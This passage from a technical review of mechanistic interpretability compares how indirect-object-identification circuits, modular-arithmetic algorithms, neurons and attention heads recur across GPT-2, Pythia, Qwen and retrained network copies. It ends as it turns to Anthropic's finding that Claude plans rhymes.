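The usual score for this task is the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. When Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads outside the circuit, the network kept 87% of that score. The circuit did less well on a harder test of whether it and the full network still behave alike after losing the same heads. For some combinations of heads, their scores differed by as much as 3.09. Searches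 for the circuit in other networks therefore started from a description that Wang and colleagues knew was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues looked only briefly at a second network, GPT-2 medium. A small number of its heads also affected the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour than that of GPT-2 small's name movers. They still expected much of what they had found to appear in other networks, and compared GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology. They also guessed that GPT-2 small has backup name movers because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network may have learned to cope with missing parts. Testing that guess requires a second network trained without dropout.

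### GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran the fuller test in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether a network reuses the IOI circuit for a different task, naming the colour of one of three objects described in the text. GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task, so they switched to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and had to find the IOI circuit again there before they could compare the two tasks.

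One study followed Wang and colleagues' procedure on 1,000 sentences and found every type of head from the original circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detected the repeated name, three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 passed on the signal, and mover heads in later layers copied the remaining name.

The main difference was in the negative heads. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the probability of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the network less confident in its predictions, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. GPT-2 medium has one active negative head, 19.1, which attends to the second "John" and helps the network by lowering the probability of "John". Head 19.1 contributed more to the score than any other head. The heads that influence it are mostly different from those that influence the ordinary name movers.

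GPT-2 medium copies "Mary" to the output and also favours it in a second way, by making "John" less likely. Comparing only the types of heads in each network would not reveal this difference from GPT-2 small, because both networks have negative movers.

The colour task provided stronger evidence than matching labels. GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colours right, although it always chose one of the three colours on offer. The inhibition heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colours. If they work as they do in the IOI task, making them attend to the two wrong colours should make the mover heads attend less to those colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads to do this, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and it reached 93.7% when they also intervened on head 19.1 in the same way. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell, as predicted.

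The researchers had to supply the heads with information about which colours were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could have done this unaided. But a description worked out in one network did correctly predict how parts of another would affect each other.

Merullo and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL. They traced only the last step, from the heads to the output, and found that most of the important heads were movers. That supports the third step of the procedure in all four sizes of GPT-2, but leaves the first two steps untested in the two largest models.

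### Pythia at different sizes and stages of training

All the GPT-2 models come from one developer and one training recipe. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied a different family, Pythia, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits for IOI, greater-than and two other tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. The 70-million-weight model never learned the IOI task, so their detailed IOI results start with the 160-million-weight model.

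They first worked out the circuit in fully trained models. Then they asked how much of each step the known types of head could explain, using three percentages:

- the share of the heads' direct effect on the output that came from name movers and copy-suppression heads
- the share of the effect on the name movers that came from S-inhibition heads
- the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that came from induction and duplicate-token heads.

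If the network had switched to another procedure during training, at least one of these percentages should have fallen, but none fell sharply. After the circuit had formed, the percentages were generally above 50% at every network size, and the first was above 70%.

The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads replaced those that dropped out, and the network continued to do the task. A circuit mapped at 20 billion tokens would have included a head that was no longer part of it at the end of training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with more heads sharing each role.

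The circuits also differ slightly in the types of head they contain. Pythia-160M's circuit, unlike those of the larger models, has no duplicate-token heads, so it presumably relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name.

The first category also includes copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a word that appeared earlier and that the network is already likely to predict. These heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia. By the time they act there, both names are likely, and the heads mainly lower the probability of the one that appeared twice. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium does something similar, so GPT-2 small, the network researchers studied first, looks like the exception.

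The percentages are encouraging, but the tests behind them were fairly lenient. To count as a name mover, a head had to affect the output and score at least 10% on a test of whether it copies names. GPT-2 small's three name movers all scored above 95% on that test, and its average head scored below 20%. The 10% threshold may therefore exclude few heads, so whether a head counts may depend mostly on whether it affects the output. Where a percentage is just above 50%, heads with no known role could account for nearly half of that step.

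Tigges and colleagues point out that they studied only one model family, Pythia, so the consistency could come from the models' shared design and training data. They also used one training run per size, so their results can't show how much the circuit varies with the random seed.

### Chinese sentences and a network without attention heads

*The Same But Different* (2024) translated the IOI sentences into Chinese and tested whether the same heads play the same roles in both languages. It compared multilingual models, which could use one circuit for both languages, with models trained on a single language. Trott cites this paper, by Zhang and colleagues, for analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. The finding matters because two English-language models might share a circuit just because they were trained on similar text.

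*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied a network that isn't a transformer. Mamba reads text in order and carries information forward in a compressed internal state. It has no attention heads, so a description of the circuit in terms of heads could not carry over to it, even if Mamba used a similar procedure. The version studied has 370 million weights and got about 96% of the IOI sentences right. The study adapted existing tools to Mamba and partly reverse-engineered its circuit. Its main claim is that the tools work well on Mamba.

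### Pythia and Qwen compared

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. Each attention head in Pythia has its own queries, keys and values, where the values are the information it copies. Qwen2.5, like many recent models, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

Venkatesh removed heads from each network, starting with the most damaging, until the logit difference had fallen by 80%:

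| Model | Logit difference at the start | Removals needed | Layer of the most important head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 2 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 1 | 0 |

Venkatesh concludes that a network's attention design predicts better than its size how concentrated its circuits are. The pattern in the table is clear, but the removals in the two families aren't equivalent. Removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables every head that uses it, six in the 1.5-billion-weight model and seven in the other two. Venkatesh treats this as the reason the circuits are concentrated. It also means five removals in Pythia-160M disable fewer heads than one in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

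Another reason for caution is that the critical heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are in layer 0. Heads in that layer receive the tokens before any other head has processed them, so they can't use a signal from S-inhibition heads the way name movers do. In both models, the same group of layer 0 heads is also the most important one for recalling facts, such as the capital of France, so removing it may damage something the network needs for almost any task. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from the middle layers did no harm, but this control doesn't rule out general damage from removing heads in layer 0. A better check would be to measure how well the network predicts ordinary text after the removal.

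The Pythia models also preferred the right name only weakly on these sentences, with odds below 2 to 1, which makes damage to this skill harder to interpret.

The results are useful for choosing a network to study, but they measure how concentrated the damage is and don't show whether Qwen2.5 has name movers. They also can't isolate the effect of attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenisation and training recipe too, and that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

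### Six networks with one design

All the comparisons so far involve different sizes, designs or training stages. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared networks with almost the same design. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five networks of the same size from Stanford's Mistral project, which is unrelated to the company Mistral. The five Stanford networks differ from each other only in training seed. All six networks got between 98.9% and 99.8% of the IOI sentences right.

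The experiment used a form of activation patching on pairs of sentences that differ only in the repeated name. One sentence ends "John gave a drink to", so the answer is "Mary", and the other ends "Mary gave a drink to", so the answer is "John". The researchers ran the network on the first sentence, but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the final "to" with those the same heads had produced there in the second. The swap succeeded if the network then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

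For each network, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of them. Each combination was tested on 2,048 pairs of sentences, for a total of about 33.6 million swaps per network. To make sure they hadn't missed a smaller set elsewhere, they also tested each of the network's 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs of heads.

They define the size of the circuit as

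M(τ) = the smallest number of heads in any set S for which μ(S) > τ

where μ(S) is the share of sentence pairs on which swapping the heads in S changes the answer, and τ is a threshold that the researchers choose. When a network "needs" three heads at a threshold of 90%, some set of three changes the answer more than 90% of the time, and no set of one or two does.

"Needs" here means only that as few as three heads at the last word are enough to carry the difference between one answer and the other. Earlier heads still have to detect the repeated name, and later ones still have to turn the signal into an answer. The network might also work without those three, since backup heads might take over.

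The middle columns give the success rates of the best single head, the best pair of heads and the best set of three.

| Network | Best one | Best two | Best three | Needed at 90% | Needed at 95% | Smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
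| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads from the original circuit. This finding, from a different team with a different experiment, is good support for Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small. The swap gives the name movers the wrong information about which name to avoid, so they copy the wrong name.

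At any threshold from about 48% to 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the Stanford networks needs two. No pair of heads in GPT-2 small changes the answer even half the time.

The differences among the five Stanford networks are much more fragile. All five need two heads at the 90% threshold, but seeds 49 and 343 need a third at 95%. The best pairs in those two networks succeed slightly more than 90% of the time, while the best pairs in the other three succeed slightly more than 95% of the time. He and colleagues also followed seed 21 through the second half of its training. At the 95% threshold, it needed two heads, then three, then two again, while its accuracy hardly changed. So at 95%, the seeds differ no more than two checkpoints of the same network do.

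### Seed or training recipe?

GPT-2 small differs from the Stanford networks in more than its seed, so the table doesn't show that a new seed alone can change the circuit from three heads to two. Stanford trained its networks on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the text that OpenAI used, and followed its own training recipe. It also changed the attention calculation so that each layer divides its attention scores by an additional number that grows with depth. Any of these changes could have concentrated the signal in fewer heads.

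The five Stanford networks were all at 90%, which fits this explanation, since changing only the seed didn't change the number. This isn't strong evidence, though, because the comparison includes only one OpenAI network, and we don't know what OpenAI's recipe would have produced from other seeds. If the recipe made no difference and one of the six networks happened to stand out, there would be a one-in-six chance that it was OpenAI's.

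Researchers could separate the causes by training several networks with Stanford's data and the standard attention calculation. If those networks also needed two heads, the change to attention wouldn't be responsible, but if they needed three, it probably would be.

The positions of the heads are more informative about the effect of the seed. Every Stanford network's smallest set has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, which suggests that the important heads form at a similar depth in networks trained with the same recipe. GPT-2 small has its S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and its name movers in layers 9 and 10, so each pair may contain one head of each type, though this is only a guess from their positions. The swap identifies heads that carry the answer, but finding out what each one does requires checking where it attends and what it passes on, which is slower.

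### The same swap in newer models

He and colleagues ran the same kind of swap on seven newer models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, which their developers had trained further to follow instructions. The models have between 0.36 billion and 7.6 billion weights and up to 1,280 heads each. That is too many heads to test every combination, so the researchers searched for promising sets and then tested them on new sentences.

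In every model, a few heads at the last word were enough. At the 90% threshold, the smallest SmolLM2 model needed exactly three. For the other models, the experiment narrowed the minimum only to a range, such as three or four heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B and two to seven in Qwen2.5-7B. Finding one set that works shows that its number of heads is enough, but showing that this number is the minimum requires ruling out every smaller set.

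Venkatesh found that a single removal breaks the task in Qwen2.5, while He et al. found that no single head in any Qwen2.5 model was enough to change the answer 90% of the time. Both findings can be true because the experiments tested different things. Venkatesh removed a shared set of keys and values to test whether the network needed it, whereas He et al. replaced individual heads' outputs at one word to test whether they could carry the answer. A network can need a component that doesn't carry the answer. A reader comparing "one head" in one paper with "three heads" in another could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between networks.

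Small samples can create false differences too. He and colleagues tested the practice of estimating success rates from a batch of sentences and reading the circuit size directly from those estimates. With 100 sentences, this procedure accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 sentences, it still accepted 16%. Many circuit studies use small batches. Tigges and colleagues used 70 IOI sentences, and Venkatesh used 20 to score each head, though 500 for the removals. This much noise may account for a difference of one head between two networks, though broad patterns can survive it.

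Studies could also report different circuits, even for the same network, because they use different sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the task, including passive sentences and sentences with three people. It then tested circuits found with one version on the others, and some carried over well and others less so.

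### Which description carried over

The exact list of heads carried over worst to other networks. Head numbers shouldn't be expected to match, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but depth doesn't match reliably either. GPT-2 small's main name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of 12, while Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers, had a name mover in layer 4 for part of its training. Depth looks more regular among the Stanford networks, which share a training recipe.

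Like GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the larger Pythia models all have heads that detect the repeated name, heads that reduce later heads' attention to it, and heads that copy the other name. Pythia-160M, however, lacks one of the original types. Heads of the same type can also have different effects in different networks. Negative heads worsen performance on the task in GPT-2 small but improve it in GPT-2 medium, and copy-suppression heads also improve it in Pythia.

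The three-step procedure carried over best. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because any network that solves the task has to tell the repeated name from the other one. The second step, in which inhibition heads redirect the name movers, is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because a network could instead lower the repeated name's probability directly. GPT-2 medium and Pythia partly do this, but they also have inhibition heads that redirect the movers. So both have the original procedure, plus a second one that the study of GPT-2 small didn't report.

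Networks may also share structure that a list of heads doesn't capture. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for a small set of directions in a network's internal activity that carries the answer, whichever heads produce it. In all six networks tested (three sizes of GPT-2 and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families), altering activity along these directions at the last word reversed the answer. The sets were also partly alike across networks. After removing the variation explained by the task itself, the strongest correlation between two networks' sets was about 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the sentences were shuffled. However, a correlation between two networks' activity doesn't show that they computed it in the same way.

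Given this evidence, it is reasonable to expect that an unexamined English-language transformer that can do the task has some heads that copy the right name and others that steer those heads away from the repeated one. It is risky to predict how many of these heads there are, which layers they are in, or whether the network's negative heads help or hurt.

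## What do researchers learn by training many copies of the same network?

The clearest results from retrained copies come from tiny networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can work out the whole procedure each copy uses and compare the copies step by step. Studies of language models cover more realistic networks, but they mostly compare activity or attention and reveal less about what the matched parts do.

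### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which wraps round after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. They used 113 numbers instead of 12 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised those, but it got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

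By then the network had a general procedure. On a 12-hour clock, it would work like this:

1. The network places each number on a circle by storing the sine and cosine of an angle. With steps of 30°, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the sine and cosine of the two angles added together. Here the total is 420°, which is the same position as 60°.
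3. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and that total. The number 2 is at 60°, so its gap is zero and it gets the top score of 1.

The second step relies on a school identity, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In general, the score for an answer c to the sum a + b is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over a few values of k

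Each k, called a frequency, gives a different circle, where adding one moves the position k steps round. The network needs several circles because a single one barely separates neighbouring answers. The table shows some scores for 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, first with steps of 30° (k = 1) and then with steps of 150° (k = 5).

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
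| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With one circle, the correct answer beats its nearest rival by only 0.13. With two, it wins by 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. A weighted version of the formula explained 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

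They then trained four more copies from different seeds. All five networks used the same procedure, but with different frequencies:

| Network | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

There are 56 distinct frequencies to choose from, and none appears in more than two of the five networks, so the choice is largely arbitrary. With only the main network, researchers could not have known whether 14 or 35 had some special importance for adding numbers up to 113. All five networks had memorised their training sums by about pass 1,400, but they formed the general circuit at different times.

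The original study of modular addition included retrained copies, with details in an appendix. Nanda and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the modulus (the number at which sums wrap back to zero). They concluded that every network that generalised correctly used some version of the same procedure if it was trained with weight decay. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Networks trained with dropout instead spread the calculation over five to nine frequencies.

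### The Pizza algorithm

Within six months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that add in another way. They named the procedure above the Clock. It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which an attention head can do. They therefore removed this ability by training a network with constant attention, and the network still learned to add.

This network used a procedure that the researchers named the Pizza. It places the numbers on a circle as before, then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their halfway point lies towards 7 o'clock. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, but their halfway point lies towards 1 o'clock, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the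 answer from which line the halfway point is on. The areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza.

The procedure has a weak spot. The numbers 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. The scoring formulas show the same problem:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

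Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.5 for 11 and 3, and zero for 4 and 10.

This let Zhong and colleagues tell the procedures apart, because a Pizza network should be less confident about inputs that are nearly opposite. The constant-attention network was less confident about those inputs. When they isolated one of its circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Like the Clock networks, it used several circles, which here also compensate for the inputs that each circle handles poorly. One circle alone gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three together did so 91.4% of the time.

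Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that ranged from constant attention to normal attention. Those with more attention tended to use the Clock and those with less tended to use the Pizza, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed more attention to use the Clock. Some networks may combine the two.

Many of the networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Of the one-layer networks that got every held-out sum right, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. With two, three or four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those procedures for later work. Their standard for a clean circle was strict, and many of the networks had weakened attention, so we can't infer from these shares how often an ordinary transformer would use the Clock. But the variety among these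 networks means we can learn very little about a network's procedure from its perfect accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues found alternatives to the Clock mainly by changing the network's design, although they report that starting weights can matter too. Someone who had only retrained Nanda and colleagues' network from new seeds might have found the Clock every time and concluded that all networks add this way. Agreement among retrained copies therefore shows that a finding is reliable for one design, but it can't rule out a different mechanism in a slightly different design.

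### From addition to shuffling

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether networks use one procedure across a family of related tasks. Each task was based on a mathematical group, which is a set of actions that can be done one after another. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in a row gives the same result as one of the 120. The network receives two actions and has to name the single action that gives the same result.

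They proposed a procedure that works for any finite group. In this procedure, the network replaces each of the two actions with a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. It scores each possible answer by how nearly the inverse of that answer's matrix cancels the product. For the right answer, the inverse cancels it exactly. Matrices that combine in the same way as the actions are called a representation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a separate representation, so the Clock is a special case of this procedure.

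Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using two designs, seven groups, and four seeds for each combination. They found this procedure in every group and both designs. But each group has several representations, and copies of the same network differed in which ones they used, how many they used, and sometimes the order in which they learned them.

The clearest evidence comes from 50 copies of a network trained on rearranging five objects. The network that Chughtai and colleagues had studied in detail used two of the six available representations, which are the building blocks networks use for this task. These were the "sign", which records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the "standard" representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. The same two were the most common across the 50 copies. Some copies also used representations that the first network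 did not, three in all, and only the largest of the six never appeared.

Training many copies also showed that networks often learn larger representations than the task requires, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to learn the simplest ones that could do the job. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size that would have performed better with weights of the same overall size. With only two or three copies, the results could easily have matched the original guess by luck.

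Chughtai and colleagues' results support weak universality, in which networks trained in similar ways share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The results count against strong universality, in which all such networks learn the same features and circuits.

### Different algorithms or different descriptions?

The number of algorithms researchers find depends partly on how they analyse the networks. For example, networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different and messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they appeared this way because the analysis had used frequencies suited to addition.

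The fix is to reorder the numbers. On a clock with seven numbers, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, they again see that the network uses only a few frequencies. Training more copies would not have revealed this, because researchers would have repeated the same misleading analysis on each one.

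*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single algorithm at a more abstract level. According to its review of earlier work, this was in doubt because researchers had found no similarities across group tasks, and even for modular addition alone, networks without attention used every available frequency while transformers used far fewer. Chughtai and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion, since they found one procedure in all seven groups. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles, and their scoring formulas differ by a single factor, but they get from the circle to the score in different ways. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on whether that middle step matters for the question at hand.

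The broad idea extends to a very different type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise, to add numbers shown as images. It found the same kind of repeating features, combined using the same trigonometric identities. The detailed analysis covered only the simplest setting, where each number always appears as the same picture.

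### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Researchers can't yet work out everything a language model does, so they compare copies part by part. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual MLP neurons that recur among five copies of GPT-2 small and among five copies of GPT-2 medium. The copies came from the same Stanford project that supplied the retrained networks for the IOI comparison.

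They ran 100 million tokens of text through the copies and recorded how active each neuron was at each token. For each neuron i in one copy, they found the neuron in every other copy whose activity correlated with it most closely. Some correlation would occur even if single neurons had no special role, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess(i) = average over the other copies of [max r(i, j) − max r′(i, j)]

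r(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j in another copy, and r′(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and a random mixture of that copy's neurons. A neuron counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5.

Few neurons had a close match in the other copies. The share was about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304 neurons), 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. A researcher who described a randomly chosen neuron from one copy would therefore have at least a 95% chance of choosing one without a close match in the others.

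The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter of the alphabet, and the copies of GPT-2 medium share such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to negation, or to places in one part of the world. A neuron with a close match in one other copy usually had one in all of them, so comparing just two copies would have helped researchers decide which neurons to study first.

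Broader patterns recurred more reliably than single neurons. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that make a group of related tokens more likely become common after the halfway point. Near the output, neurons that make such groups less likely mostly replace them. Five Pythia models of different sizes showed much the same pattern. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' view that single neurons are usually the wrong unit to study. A copy with no closely matching neuron may still represent the same feature across several neurons.

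Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger networks may have a smaller share of universal neurons. The evidence is thin, because Pythia-160M is about the size of GPT-2 small but has a share close to that of the larger GPT-2 medium.

The percentages also depend on the cutoff, which Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled value. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2*, repeated the comparison on five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. At the last point, 5.7% of neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Most neurons had no close match at any of these cutoffs, but the exact share means little by itself. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next, so the category is fairly stable.

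Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the network's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. If this is right, GPT-2 small can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with little effect. That would be remarkable, and somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The universal neurons in the first layer had a far larger effect than those in deeper layers, so the overall result may depend heavily on that layer.

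### When and where previous-token heads form

In Trott's 36 Pythia networks, the timing of when previous-token heads formed was more consistent than their location. He tracked the strongest attention to the previous token in each network through training, and the resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes.

In the smallest Pythia model, these heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random seed, so researchers studying one copy would have seen only one of those locations.

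The findings on location also depended more on how Trott measured them. When he measured attention to the previous token relative to each token's attention to itself, the results on location changed but those on timing did not.

### Attention heads in 1,210 networks

Bali and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, training 1,210 networks. These were copies of 26 versions of a GPT-style transformer, which differed in the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, the training method and whether they had MLPs. The team trained 50 copies of each of the 24 smaller versions and five copies of each of the other two, which were versions of GPT-2 small.

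Their stability score measures how well a head's attention matches that of its closest counterpart in each of the other copies. For head i in one copy and head j in the same layer of another, it starts from

s(i, j) = average over prompts p of cos(Aᵢ(p), Bⱼ(p))

Aᵢ(p) and Bⱼ(p) are the two heads' attention tables for prompt p, and cos is their cosine similarity. The stability of head i is then

S(i) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ maxⱼ s(i, j), summed over the other N − 1 copies

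With three copies, a head whose best matches in the other two scored 0.9 and 0.5 would have a stability of 0.7. A stability of 1 means each of the other copies has a head with identical attention on all the prompts.

In a version with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, about 0.70 in the fifth, and higher again in the last layers. Deeper networks generally had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In networks with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. In GPT-2 small, that range includes layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, so most heads that lacked a counterpart in the same layer also lacked one in other layers.

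Some heads are much less likely than others to turn up again in another copy, and studying one copy can't reveal this. Attention tables contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated heads score above zero, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that the heads are 70% the same. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours in the same network, which makes a good match easier to find. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, which may explain part of the dip in their scores. Subtracting a chance baseline, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons, would show how much of the dip this explains.

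Stability also depended on prompt length. It fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so scores from studies with prompts of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

### The effect of weight decay

Bali and colleagues trained every design with two optimisers, the methods that adjust the weights during training. They used Adam and AdamW, which is Adam with a form of weight decay. AdamW clearly made heads more stable across copies in networks with 8 or 12 layers and in all networks without MLPs, but it made little difference in shallow networks with MLPs. Networks trained with the two optimisers predicted text almost equally well.

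This may be because weight decay stops some weights from growing very large. Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads, and AdamW kept the heads' outputs smaller. Whatever the cause, how often a mechanism recurs depends partly on the training recipe. Two teams could train the same design on the same text, get equally good models and still disagree about whether its heads are universal.

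### The steadier residual stream

The copies were more similar in their residual streams, the numbers that every layer reads and adds to. This could explain how copies with different heads produce similar outputs, since different heads may add up to much the same total.

The residual-stream and head scores are on different scales, because Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment for the residual stream. This measures whether prompts that produce similar activity in one copy also do so in another. It ignores rotations of the activity, so it can give a high score even when two copies store the same information along different directions. The result is still a good reason to look for shared mechanisms in the residual stream as well as in individual heads.

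### Matching attention and matching function

Bali and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time in a single copy of each design and measured how much worse the copy became at predicting text. In later layers, disabling the less stable heads tended to harm predictions slightly more. The correlations were small and noisy, so this is only a hint. If it held up, it would complicate circuit research, because the most important heads in those layers could be the ones that researchers are least likely to find in another copy.

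The experiment doesn't show whether matched heads have the same function, since heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects, as name movers and negative name movers do. Matching by attention could also miss heads that do have the same function, because if several tokens carry the same information, two heads could read it from different tokens.

A stronger test would match heads by their attention and then disable or patch both heads in each pair to see whether the predictions change in the same way. Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their copies, so other researchers could run this test without training new networks.

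## Can outsiders test findings made inside closed commercial models?

Outsiders can test whether a finding from a closed model also holds in open models, but they can't repeat the original experiment in the closed model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and patching or steering a network requires access to its internal activity. The closed-model result that outsiders have tested most is Anthropic's finding that Claude plans rhymes, and Anthropic has also kept the transcoder it used for that finding private.

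Outsiders can't rerun the original code on Claude, write new code for it, or try another method on it, so they can't do any of the three same-network checks. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, say that nobody can independently reproduce the rhyme finding, because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, calls the finding a "single-lab observation" until someone reproduces it on independently trained models.

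That leaves the new-network test. If it fails, outsiders can't go back to Claude to rule out a mistake in the original finding.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads up to it.

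Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku plans. Later papers describe the evidence as follows:

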